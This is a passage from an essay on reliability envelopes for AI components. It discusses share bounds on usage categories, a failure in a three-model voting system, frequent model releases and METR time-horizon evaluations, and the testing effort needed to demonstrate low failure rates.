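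The profile is weaker still as a description of use. It is declared, not measured, and the two categories depend on the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. With a usage log and categories that are visible in the request, the method would give each category a range of possible shares. If m of M logged requests belong to it, the share lies between

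m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

where s is a small number that represents the weight of prior opinion. With s = 2, a category with 2 of 10 requests has a share of 17% to 33%, while one with 20 of 100 has a share of 19.6% to 21.6%. The operator can then see whether more testing or a longer log would do more to narrow the failure rate. In the chemical study, the answer was more testing.

### Why these envelopes go out of date

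The voting system failed once, after a server error lost Gemini's reply. The vote fell back on the other two models, and one of them omitted a hazard statement. The error changed the system for that request without changing any of the three models.

Models change as well. Tunctürk and colleagues used undated model names for GPT-5-mini and Gemini, so a supplier could have replaced either model without a change to their code. New releases are frequent. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by late November OpenAI had released Sol 6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a standard time-horizon evaluation and skips some models.

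The harness and scaffold can change an envelope even when the model stays the same. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before each evaluation, because a poor choice causes failures that have little to do with the model. An operator who uses different tools has a different component and may get a different horizon. Changes to the test also shift the estimates. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) added tasks and new testing software, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 50% horizon from 289 to 320 minutes. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

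Two assumptions behind conventional envelopes therefore fail. The first is that the component stays fixed while engineers collect evidence about it. A company can restore this assumption by storing an open-weight model and its harness on its own computers, but it then forgoes improvements. The second is that engineers can list the conditions of use. This is still feasible for a system that only reads chemical safety pages, but much harder for an assistant that accepts any request.

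The same statistical requirements still apply. A horizon needs a stated success rate and a stated set of tasks, a vote-counter needs testing like any other part, and repeated runs of one task are no substitute for new tasks. Operators should also still repeat a fixed set of tests before each release, which Tunctürk and colleagues recommend whenever the model, the prompt or the mixture of requests changes. However, limited time for checking results lowers the level of reliability an operator can demonstrate. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure. If one person can check ten results a working day and the supplier replaces the model every two months, collecting the evidence will take six weeks, and it will be out of date less than three weeks later.
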